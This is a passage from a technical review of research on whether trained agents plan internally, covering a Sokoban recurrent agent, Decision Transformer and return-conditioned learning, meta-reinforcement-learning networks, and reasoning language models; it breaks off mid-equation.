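Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step in a large level where a route ran into a dead end. When they replaced the negative values at the wall with positive ones, the network kept the route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected, because short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions.

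The mechanism also explains why the agent fails on larger boards. A planned route fades as it gets longer, and training on small boards never required very long routes. In one family of zigzag levels, the network succeeded on boards up to 15×15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25×25. Because this account of the mechanism predicts how to repair the agent, it is more convincing than one that only fits the agent's past behaviour.

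### Whether the agent evaluates its plans

The agent clearly forms plans, and they influence its actions. The researchers have reached different conclusions about whether it meets the remaining condition for planning, which is evaluating plans by predicting their consequences. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the sense of generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations. The benefit of idle steps also did not track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in a level. They thought the network might instead use heuristics to improve a single plan.

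The later analysis of the weights partly revises this picture. The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, and negative values at walls mark impossible pushes. The network therefore predicts some consequences of a route and discards routes that fail. It also briefly holds competing routes and chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path channel to a measure of how good a push would be.

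However, that value does not represent the return. Each step reduces the reward in training, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the path channels do not encode length. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and initialised the network's memory with all but two squares of each route. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two, it chose the shorter.

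The agent therefore evaluates its plans in a limited way, by checking whether a route works and tending to keep the first one that does. Unlike MuZero's search, it does not compare expected returns. The evidence for evaluation still goes further here than in Leela's network, where nobody has found the step that rejects a bad line.

The agent is also relevant to Turner's question about what a trained planner aims at. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, making reward impossible, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. Its planning seems to aim at connecting boxes to targets, which earned reward in training, rather than at reward itself. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a learned objective through its own internal reasoning. The label fits if such a simple objective counts, but the agent has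 no representation of its training or of reward as something it could influence.

Parts of the agent's behaviour remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box, then another, then returns to the first to save steps, and the known mechanism does not explain when it will switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

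### Other networks and another game

The DRC's architecture helps policy gradient training a great deal. Its memory has a place for every square, its kernels connect neighbouring squares, and the rules of Sokoban are the same everywhere on the board, so the network needs to learn only small local rules to build a route. The training method alone was evidently not enough. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the agent solved 74% of standard levels instead of 99%, and a smaller network with ordinary memory gained nothing from idle steps.

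The result is fairly robust within this family of networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starting weights and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Bush and colleagues found decodable plans in a version with nine layers and one tick per move, which is closer to a standard recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of new levels, and five idle steps let it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. A version with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of new levels, and the idle steps let it solve another 0.8% of medium levels, although probes could decode plans from it too.

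Bush and colleagues also studied a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, a feedforward network that keeps no memory between moves. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned where the boxes should go and then how to get to them. Adding probe vectors redirected the agent most reliably in the first block, even though the probes there were less accurate. These results are good preliminary evidence that planning in Sokoban does not require a recurrent network. It is less clear that the ResNet evaluates its plans. The paper shows its developing routes for four levels, and in two of them the network had not found a working plan by the tenth block.

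The evidence from a second game is weaker. In Mini PacMan, an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and a pill lets it eat the ghosts for a while. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on the game and found little sign of the agent-movement map from Sokoban. Probes that predicted only the next 16 steps worked better, though their scores were still fairly low. The decoded paths often led to a pill or to a ghost the agent could eat, and they changed frequently. Frequent changes would make sense in a game with moving enemies, where long-range plans soon go out of date. But the Mini PacMan study includes no interventions, so it does not show that these paths guide the agent. Like Sokoban, the game also takes place on a grid, and the agent uses the same kind of network. Bush and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

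*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) used the Sokoban study to test automated research. Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it forms internal plans, but withheld the published answers and internet access. Over three runs, the groups recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They did best at decoding future actions and states, had more difficulty with interventions, and did not discover the two-way search. This is a reanalysis rather than an independent replication, because Chung is also an author of the original study and the groups received an already trained agent. Still, the result makes it less likely that the main findings depend on one team's choice of probes.

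The other automated systems in the comparison recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings. Du and Chung think these systems chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which spoiled their later experiments. A researcher who made the same choices could easily have concluded that the agent does not plan.

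## Decision Transformer: actions conditioned on a good outcome

The Sokoban agent learned from its own attempts and was trained to increase its return. Decision Transformer is instead trained to predict what other agents did in recordings, whether they acted well or badly. The user gets good behaviour from it by requesting a high return. This works in many tasks, but finding the action that usually accompanies success is a different calculation from finding the action most likely to cause it.

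### Training and use

Before training, a program computes the remaining return at every step of each recorded episode, or trajectory, as the undiscounted sum of the rewards still to come. The network, a transformer, reads the most recent steps (up to 50 in the Atari games), including the current state and remaining return, and predicts the current action. It doesn't have to predict the next state or the reward, and Chen and colleagues found no improvement when they added those predictions. The program around the network contains no world model and no search.

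Decision Transformer was tested on four Atari games, using 500,000 recorded steps from each, against conservative Q-learning, a strong method for learning the values of actions from recordings. Decision Transformer scored higher in Breakout and Seaquest and slightly lower in Pong. In Qbert it reached only 15% of a professional player's score, compared with 104% for conservative Q-learning. On nine sets of recordings of simulated running and hopping robots, it averaged 74.7 points, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning.

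Much of this success may be selective imitation. Chen and colleagues also trained a network to copy only the best tenth of the recorded data, with no returns in its input. On eight sets of robot recordings, this network averaged 56.7 points, compared with 56.1 for Decision Transformer. In Atari, where data were scarce, copying the best tenth worked badly, so Decision Transformer apparently learned something useful from the poorer episodes too. It also relied on its recent history, and its score in Pong fell from 106 to 2.5 when its input was only the current step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the recorded policies it is continuing.

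### Requested and achieved returns

When Chen and colleagues varied the requested return, the achieved return rose and fell with it in every task. In Pong and two of the robot tasks, the achieved return matched the request almost exactly. Seaquest is the only game they name where the model beat the best episode in its data. They requested 1,450 points there, about five times the recorded maximum, and the model averaged 1,129. However, a network that imitated all the recordings without a requested return averaged 969, so the request explains only a small part of the model's score.

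Requesting a higher return than any in the training data usually fails. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that achieved returns follow the requested return up to about the recorded maximum, then drop sharply. MuZero has no such built-in limit, because it searches for the best return it can find and nobody has to guess that return in advance.

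### A gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5$. The recordings contain both actions equally often.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used Bayes' rule to write down what a perfect network would learn from unlimited data. If $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the share of recorded agents that chose $a$ in state $s$, then for a requested return $g$ it is

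$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

A request for 10 therefore gives the risky action a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

Every recorded agent that won 10 had gambled, so the network gambles. It would do so even if only one recorded agent in a thousand had gambled. More data would make the estimate more accurate but wouldn't change the choice. A planner would compare the average results, 1 for the safe action and −3.5 for the gamble, and take the safe action.

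Someone who knows the game could request 1 and get the safe action every time, but lowering the request does not always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) used a gamble with three equally common actions. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third is worse still. Of the recorded agents that received exactly 1, a third had taken the second action, so a network that copies them takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17. In the paper's tests, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best, whereas conservative Q-learning always received 1.

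In some games, no requested return makes the model reliably choose the best action. Suppose the only returns are 0 and 1, and the good action succeeds 90% of the time but only 10% of the recorded agents chose it. The other 90% chose an action that succeeds 10% of the time. Each action then produces a success in 9% of all episodes, so a model asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. Its success rate is 50%, although always choosing the good action would give 90%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used an example of this form to show that the bias can remain whatever return the user requests.

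Paster and colleagues proved that the network can consistently achieve a requested outcome if and only if, in the recordings that share this outcome, the environment responds to actions with its usual probabilities. The gamble violates this condition because it always succeeds in the recordings that end with 10. An agent that copies those recordings therefore acts as if the gamble cannot fail.

The problem also appears in larger games. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer reached the target tile in 57% of games. Training on twenty times as much data made no difference. The problem had not shown up in most standard tests because their environments are deterministic or nearly so.

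### Joining two recordings

Even without randomness, a request for success can fail when no single recording contains the whole solution. Suppose the data contain three kinds of episode in equal numbers:

```
A -> M -> dead end     return 0
A -> side room         return 0
B -> M -> goal         return 1
```

An agent that starts at A should go to M and then to the goal. Value iteration finds this route by first giving M a value of 1, because the goal is one move away, and then giving A a value of 1, because M is one move away.

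None of the episodes from A had a return of 1, so a return-conditioned network has no suitable example to copy, and the formula is undefined for that request. If the request is 0, the agent goes to M half the time. It has received no reward by then, so the request is still 0 and the agent continues to the dead end. Changing the request to 1 at M would help a network whose input includes only the present state and the request. It might not help Decision Transformer, whose input also includes the agent's earlier visit to A, because no recorded agent with that history reached the goal.

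Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed this in a task where a point moves around a wall. Some recordings led from the start to a place halfway along, and others led from elsewhere to the goal. A simple return-conditioned network without history did nearly as well as methods that learn values, but Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added recordings that led away from the start in the wrong direction, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common route, not by using the requested return.

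*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proved that the weakness can persist even if the environment is deterministic and the data include every action in every state. The training examples contain states, remaining returns and actions, but not the individual rewards. Two environments with different rewards can therefore produce identical training examples but require different actions, so a network that sees only the current state and requested return cannot choose correctly in both.

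The result seems to conflict with the shortest-path example of Chen and colleagues. They trained the network on 1,000 random walks through a graph with 20 nodes, and 15.8% of the paths it produced were new combinations of recorded pieces. But in that example the network also predicted which returns were possible from each node, and they combined those predictions with a strong preference for short paths. The request could therefore improve along the way, as it does in the example above when it changes to 1 at M.

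### When the method finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave three conditions for a return-conditioned policy to do nearly as well as the user requests:

1. From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return.
2. Each action has one fixed result, with exceptions at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the time.
3. After every step, the request falls by exactly the reward received.

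If an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the average request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

With ten steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one recorded episode in a hundred has the requested return, the bound rises to 10.2, which exceeds the possible 10 and so guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment $\varepsilon$ is zero, so requesting the best achievable return gives the best policy, provided the data contain episodes with that return from every starting state.

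The grid in the first section meets these conditions. It has four six-move routes, and a random walk takes one of them about once in a thousand episodes, so a request for −6 would work with enough recordings. In longer tasks, good episodes can be far too rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task in which a useful return turns up less than once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes. When the task length $H$ is twenty steps, that means more than ten billion recordings. A method that learns values needs only examples of the individual moves, because it combines them itself.

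Return conditioning has one theoretical advantage over learning values. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of tasks in which a small network of fixed size can represent the best return-conditioned policy, while a comparable Q-learning network must grow in proportion to the number of states to meet the usual conditions for learning correctly. When recordings of expert play are already available, copying that play may be much easier than learning accurate values.

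### Repairs, and whether they add planning

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, replaces the return with a quantity that doesn't depend on luck. It sorts the recorded episodes into groups, and training adjusts the groups so that they help predict the agent's actions but not how the environment responds. ESPER labels each episode with the average return of its group and trains the network on these labels. In the two-action gamble, ideal groups would separate the safe episodes from the risky ones and label them 1 and −3.5. A request for 1 would then always produce the safe action. In 2048, ESPER raised the success rate from 57% to 81%.

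ESPER uses a next-state predictor only to form the groups. When the agent acts, the network still maps the state and the request directly to an action. The fix improves what the network learns about consequences but adds no built-in planning at decision time.

Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, can solve both problems. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses it to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state and the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, then trains a transformer on the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, instead of the return. In the gamble, the recorded agents receive −1.25 on average, so the safe action has an advantage of 2.25 and the risky one −2.25. Another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and this prediction becomes the request. The agent now acts on an evaluation of consequences,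 but that evaluation was computed and stored during training. If a wall moved, the stored values would be out of date, and the agent would have no way to compute new ones before its next move.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, made a smaller change. At every state, their agent requests the highest return that any recorded agent achieved from there, regardless of its earlier request. In the example with two recordings, it would request 1 at M and reach the goal. At A the highest recorded return is still 0, so it would go to M only half the time. They prove that an extended version that takes more steps into account can find the best policy that the data support. A learned function supplies the best return from the present state, and the agent does not search through future states when it acts, although they describe it as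 looking ahead for that return.

Zhou and colleagues instead added a world model. Their method learns to predict the environment and the recorded agents' actions, simulates new episodes, and trains a return-conditioned policy on the promising ones. A simulated agent may go from A to M and then to the goal, which supplies the missing example. Like Dreamer, the method uses its world model in training and then acts without it.

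Trajectory Transformer is the clearest case of planning among these methods. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained a transformer to predict the whole recording, including states and rewards. To choose an action, the program runs a beam search, which extends a limited number of possible futures step by step and keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted remaining return. The agent can then carry out the first action of the best sequence and search again. The program forms possible courses of action, predicts their results and acts on the comparison, so it meets all three conditions for planning. Its predictions were also unusually good, and for a simulated humanoid they still looked like real movement after 100 steps.

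On the robot recordings, the better version of Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 points, slightly more than Decision Transformer's 74.7. The difference was much larger in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. The AntMaze recordings contain many useful pieces of routes but few complete ones. Predicted returns were too uninformative to guide the search there, so Janner and colleagues used action values from implicit Q-learning, a dynamic programming method.

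| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Implicit Q-learning | Trajectory Transformer with Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 59.2 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Medium maze, "play" data | 0.0 | 71.2 | 93.3 |
| Medium maze, "diverse" data | 0.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Large maze, "play" data | 0.0 | 39.6 | 66.7 |
| Large maze, "diverse" data | 0.0 | 47.5 | 60.0 |
| Average | 11.8 | 63.2 | 84.0 |

Stored values account for most of the improvement over Decision Transformer, and search adds another 21 points to the average.

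Search does not by itself solve the problem with the gamble. Trajectory Transformer predicts the environment's responses the same way it predicts the agent's actions, so if its search finds one future where the gamble wins and another where it loses, it keeps the winning one. A planner has to average over what it cannot control and maximise only over its own choices. Gao and colleagues mention a later method that separates the two by using one transformer for the policy and another for the environment.

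### Where conditioning and reinforcement learning coincide

Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning and conditioning on success have the same solution. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps a language model close to its original version. If $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of an answer $x$ and $r(x)$ its reward, training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

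$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the solution is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Substituting $p_0(x) = Z\,p^*(x)\,e^{-r(x)/\beta}$ into the objective gives

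$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

The first term is constant, and the last sum is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the original model is correct 20% of the time. The solution is correct 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their original proportions, so the solution approaches the original model conditioned on success. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the strength of the penalty as setting how far the model treats the reward as certain evidence. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

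The match is exact here because the model writes the whole of $x$. In an environment, an episode also contains events that the agent doesn't control. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for whole trajectories, but if the environment is random, the formula also makes lucky events more likely, which no policy can do. An agent that can change only its action probabilities has a different solution for a single choice:

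$$\text{conditioning: } \mu(a)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid a\bigr] \qquad\quad \text{penalised reward: } \mu(a)\,e^{\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]/\beta}$$

Both expressions are proportional to the probability of $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance outcomes. They agree if each action always has the same result. In the two-action gamble with $\beta = 1$, the expression for conditioning gives the risky action a probability of 99.9%, because the exponential gives the rare win of 10 a very large weight. The expression for penalised reward gives the safe action a probability of 98.9%.

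The equivalence therefore supports convergence between two training methods only when there is no outside luck, and only for the best possible behaviour. Like the theorem about MuZero's visit counts, it doesn't show how a network produces that behaviour. The formula would be the same whether the network found correct answers by planning internally or by recognising familiar problems.

### Whether the network plans internally

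No study appears to have decoded plans from a return-conditioned model and then changed them, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent, so whether such models plan internally seems to be untested. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) examined a variant of Decision Transformer and found attention heads that focus on particular actions. This shows which parts of the input the network uses, but not whether it represents future states.

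Chen and colleagues came slightly closer with a task in which the agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. They trained a version of the network that also predicted the return. Its estimate of success changed during the episode, and it attended to moments such as picking up the key. The network can therefore learn to predict an outcome well in advance. But it was explicitly trained to make this prediction, and nobody tested whether the prediction affects its choice of action.

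The formula for the perfect network also leaves open whether the network plans. It contains $P(g \mid s, a)$, the probability that an action leads to the requested return. A network could compute this by simulating what follows, or it could learn directly which actions go with which returns. Training on recordings of agents that plan might favour internal planning, since predicting a planner's move can require working out its plan. Recordings of random walks contain no plan to copy, but a network trained on them might still benefit from working out routes if it has to handle many unfamiliar mazes.

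To test for planning, researchers could train probes to read an agent's future route from the network's activations in a maze with a short and a long route, then change only the requested return. If the decoded route switched before the agent moved, the network would have represented a course of action that fits the request. Researchers could then edit the route in the activations to test whether it controls the next move, and block the route in the maze with a new wall to test whether the network checks where the route leads.

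## Recurrent agents trained or evolved across many tasks

The Sokoban agent kept facing new levels, but the rules never changed and it could always see the whole board. In other experiments, the agent has to discover something new in every episode, such as which lever gives a reward or where the goal is. Training on a series of such tasks can produce a network that learns while its weights stay fixed, much like the one Branwen imagined in his two-lever example. Researchers have also looked for planning in these networks, but an agent acting from habit can pass the test they used most.

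### Learning with fixed weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, giving it its last action and the resulting reward as input. The network's memory lets it keep track of what it has tried. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) developed the same idea in parallel in *RL²*. They describe a slow learning algorithm that sets the network's weights, which in turn encode a fast learning algorithm.

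In the simplest experiment, a network with 48 units chose between two levers for 100 pulls per episode. Each lever gave a reward with its own probability, and both probabilities changed between episodes. After 20,000 episodes of policy gradient training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on new pairs of levers. The best training runs lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the optimal method. A version that did not receive its past rewards as input did no better than chance.

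The learning procedure inside the network can differ greatly from the one that trained it. In a later experiment, the payoffs were stable in some periods and changed often in others. The training algorithm's learning rate was 0.00005, but the trained network adjusted its choices as if its own learning rate were thousands of times higher, and it learned faster when the payoffs changed often.

Another network had five pulls on eleven levers. One lever, the target, gave a reward of 5, and nine others gave 1. Lever eleven gave between 0.1 and 1, and ten times its reward was the target's number. The network learned to pull lever eleven first and then the target four times, for an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. Trying the other levers one by one until the target turns up averages 11. The network could accept a low reward first to get higher rewards later without any foresight, because the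 informative lever was always in the same place. It could follow the rule "pull lever eleven, then the lever it indicates" without predicting anything. These experiments therefore show adaptation but not planning.

The learned procedures are also specialised. Networks trained on pairs of levers whose reward probabilities added up to 1 did worse when the two probabilities were independent. Training can also fail. In a task where the agent had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures gave a reward, only 14 of 50 networks with the same settings reached the highest possible score. Those 14 needed just one trial with each new pair.

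### The two-step task

Psychologists use the two-step task to test whether people and animals take account of where their actions lead. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave the task to a recurrent network while developing a theory that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in a way similar to how the network was trained.

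In their version, each trial begins with a choice between left and right. Left leads to state 1 80% of the time (the common transition) and to state 2 the other 20% (the rare transition). For right, the percentages are reversed. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial. The action that usually leads to the better state earns a reward on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of trials, compared with 26% for the other action.

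Suppose an agent goes left, reaches state 2 by a rare transition and gets a reward. A learner that repeats whatever paid will go left again. A learner that knows the transitions will go right, because that is the usual way to reach state 2. If both states start with a value of 0.5 and the reward raises the value of state 2 to 0.75, this learner calculates

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.55, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.70$$

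The two learners behave differently only after rare transitions:

| Last trial | Learner that repeats what paid | Learner that uses the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Wang and colleagues trained the network by policy gradient for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, then froze its weights. All eight copies they trained made choices that followed the pattern in the last column. They also examined one copy's prediction errors, the differences between the value it expected and what it then found. A programmed planner's errors explained 89% of the variation in the network's errors. After they removed what the planner had in common with a programmed model-free learner, the model-free learner's errors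 explained almost none of it.

### Habits that look like planning

The same pattern can arise in an agent that never predicts where an action leads. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several such agents. One follows a fixed set of responses:

- after a reward in state 1, or no reward in state 2, go left;
- after a reward in state 2, or no reward in state 1, go right.

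These responses reproduce the last column of the table exactly. Model-free training can produce them because a reward in state 2 is a reliable cue that going right will be rewarded on the next trial. Researchers can detect this habit by checking whether trials before the last one affect the agent's choices, as they would for a planner.

A more sophisticated habit also passes that test. The agent uses all its past rewards to estimate which state is currently better, then applies the rule "go left if state 1 is better, and right if state 2 is better". With the reward probabilities in Wang and colleagues' version, one reward in state 2 would raise the estimated chance that state 2 is better from 50% to 90%. The agent models which state is more likely to give a reward, but it doesn't use a model of what its actions do. In the simulations, it got about as much reward as the planner and behaved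 very similarly.

Even a learner that simply repeats rewarded actions can look like a planner. When it strongly prefers one action, that action is usually the correct one. If the better state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other state 20%, a correct choice leads to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one on 80% of trials. An incorrect choice does so on only 20%. The learner therefore tends to repeat its choice after the same events as a planner, but it does so because of a preference it already had. Akam and colleagues removed this effect by including the correctness of the last choice in the statistical analysis.

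The network that Wang and colleagues trained passed the test based on several earlier trials, which is evidence against the simplest habit. The comparison of prediction errors is less helpful because their programmed planner also kept an estimate of which state was better, so an agent with the more sophisticated habit could have similar expectations and make similar errors. The network also had ample opportunity to learn such a habit. It trained for a million trials with fixed transition probabilities, whereas people in these experiments typically complete about 200. In 2016, after getting the same pattern from an earlier network, Wang and colleagues wrote that they suspected that network worked in this model-free way. The two-step result therefore shows that the network adapts using the structure of the task, but not that it plans.

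Akam and colleagues could distinguish the sophisticated habit from planning by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. The differences were small even with 100,000 simulated trials. Researchers can collect that much data from an artificial agent, but its mechanism may match neither model.

They also proposed changing the task so that the transitions sometimes reverse. Suppose state 2 is better and left becomes the usual way to reach it. The habit still chooses right, while a planner that keeps its model up to date switches to left. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) uses a version in which a cue signals each reversal. The reversals make a simple habit harder to learn, but there are still only four combinations of better state and transition pattern, so a network trained on all four could learn a response to each.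 A more convincing test needs far more situations than the network could learn one by one.

A further problem with the original task is that planning earns no extra reward, so there is no reason to expect training for reward to favour a planner. Common transitions occur only 70% of the time, there is a second choice in each state, and the reward probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a learner that repeats rewarded choices did so on 55.8%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, also found no benefit from planning in this design. In a simplified version closer to the one Wang and colleagues used, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the other learner on 59.4%.

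### An agent that learns when to imagine a route

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a recurrent network on 4×4 mazes with about 270 million possible combinations of walls, goal and starting position. The agent could see the walls but had to find the goal. Each time it reached the goal, it received a reward and was placed on a random square, from which it could return to the goal for another reward. An episode lasted 20 seconds, and each move took 0.4 seconds.

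The agent could also choose to stop and imagine a route, which took 0.12 seconds. It then sampled moves from its own policy and predicted the square each would reach, stopping after eight moves or when it imagined reaching the goal. The program fed the imagined moves back into the network, along with whether they had reached the goal, and the network could use these to choose its next action. Since imagining a route takes 0.3 times as long as a move, it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average.

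After training, the agent imagined a route on about 30% of its steps. It did so most often when it was far from the goal and at the start of a new route. The 94 people who attempted the same task also tended to think longer in these situations. Nothing in the program specified when to stop or how to use the result. The agent learned both by policy gradient, and its weights stayed fixed during testing.

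When the agent imagines a route, it forms a possible course of action, predicts whether that would lead to the goal, and uses the result in choosing its next move. This is planning, but the programmers built in most of the procedure. They wrote the routine for imagining routes and explicitly trained the network to predict its next position and the goal's location. The experiment shows that policy gradient training can teach an agent to use planning when the means are available and planning takes few resources, but not that such training would produce the procedure itself.

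The agent made more than half of its moves without stopping to imagine a route immediately beforehand. A single network can therefore plan in some situations and respond directly in others, which makes it harder to say whether a training method produces planners or heuristics. Testing the agent in only one kind of situation could give the wrong impression of it.

### Prediction learned from reward alone

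Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, investigated whether an agent would learn to predict its environment if nobody trained it to do so. They often prevented it from seeing. At each step, the policy received the real observation with probability $p$, and otherwise it received the output of a second network, $M$:

$$o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p \\ M(o_t, a_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

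Here $s_{t+1}$ is the real observation, $o_t$ is the observation the policy received at the previous step, real or not, and $a_t$ is the action it took. Both networks were trained only to increase reward, with a version of REINFORCE that works on a population of agents and is related to evolution strategies. Training never compared $M$'s output with the real observation.

In one task, the agent had to move a cart so that a hanging pole swung upright and stayed there. It succeeded most of the time when it saw only one frame in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty. To find out what $M$ had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it, using it as a simulator, and then tested them in the real environment. Some of these policies could swing the pole up and balance it for a short time.

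This worked best with models from agents that had seen only about 3% to 5% of frames. Agents that saw more frames did not need a predictor and did not learn one. The best models produced better policies than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation, but this advantage disappeared when the explicitly trained network was ten times as wide. The predictions were still imperfect, and in one simulated environment the pole balanced at a tilt.

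These results show that training for reward can produce prediction when the agent needs it. They support part of Branwen's argument from evolution, that a process without foresight can create a system that models its surroundings. But the designers had already given the agent a separate network that took an observation and an action and returned another observation, so training only had to turn that network into a predictor. They also usually kept the policy small so that it could not use outputs that looked nothing like real observations.

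The agent also did not plan. $M$ estimated what the agent would currently see after the action it had taken, and the policy reacted to that estimate. The program never used $M$ to compare the results of different actions. Good performance does not guarantee an accurate model. Freeman and colleagues showed that, for the easier task of keeping an upright pole balanced, a controller designed for a badly wrong model often works in the real system.

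A direct test of convergence would be to train the same network on the same tasks by policy gradient and by evolution, then compare what the two versions compute. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) has much of this design. It compares PPO with evolution strategies on tasks from partly hidden mazes to video games, using three types of recurrent network. It examines how the networks' activations change over time, but two networks could have similar dynamics without either of them planning. Researchers could take a network trained by each method, decode each agent's future route in a maze and alter it, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. If changing the represented route redirected one agent and not the other, the two training methods would have produced different mechanisms for the same task.

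## Language models: written and internal planning

A language model can plan in its activations, as the Sokoban agent does, or in text, by writing down an approach, checking it and starting again before it answers. Policy gradient training that rewards only correct final answers produces a lot of this text. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. Language models also prepare some words before writing them, but mostly only a short distance ahead.

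### Reward for the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company took a large pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples, and applied reinforcement learning to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek instructed the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. A program compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for using the right format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

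The training method, GRPO, replaces the learned baseline of other policy gradient methods with a comparison within a group. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

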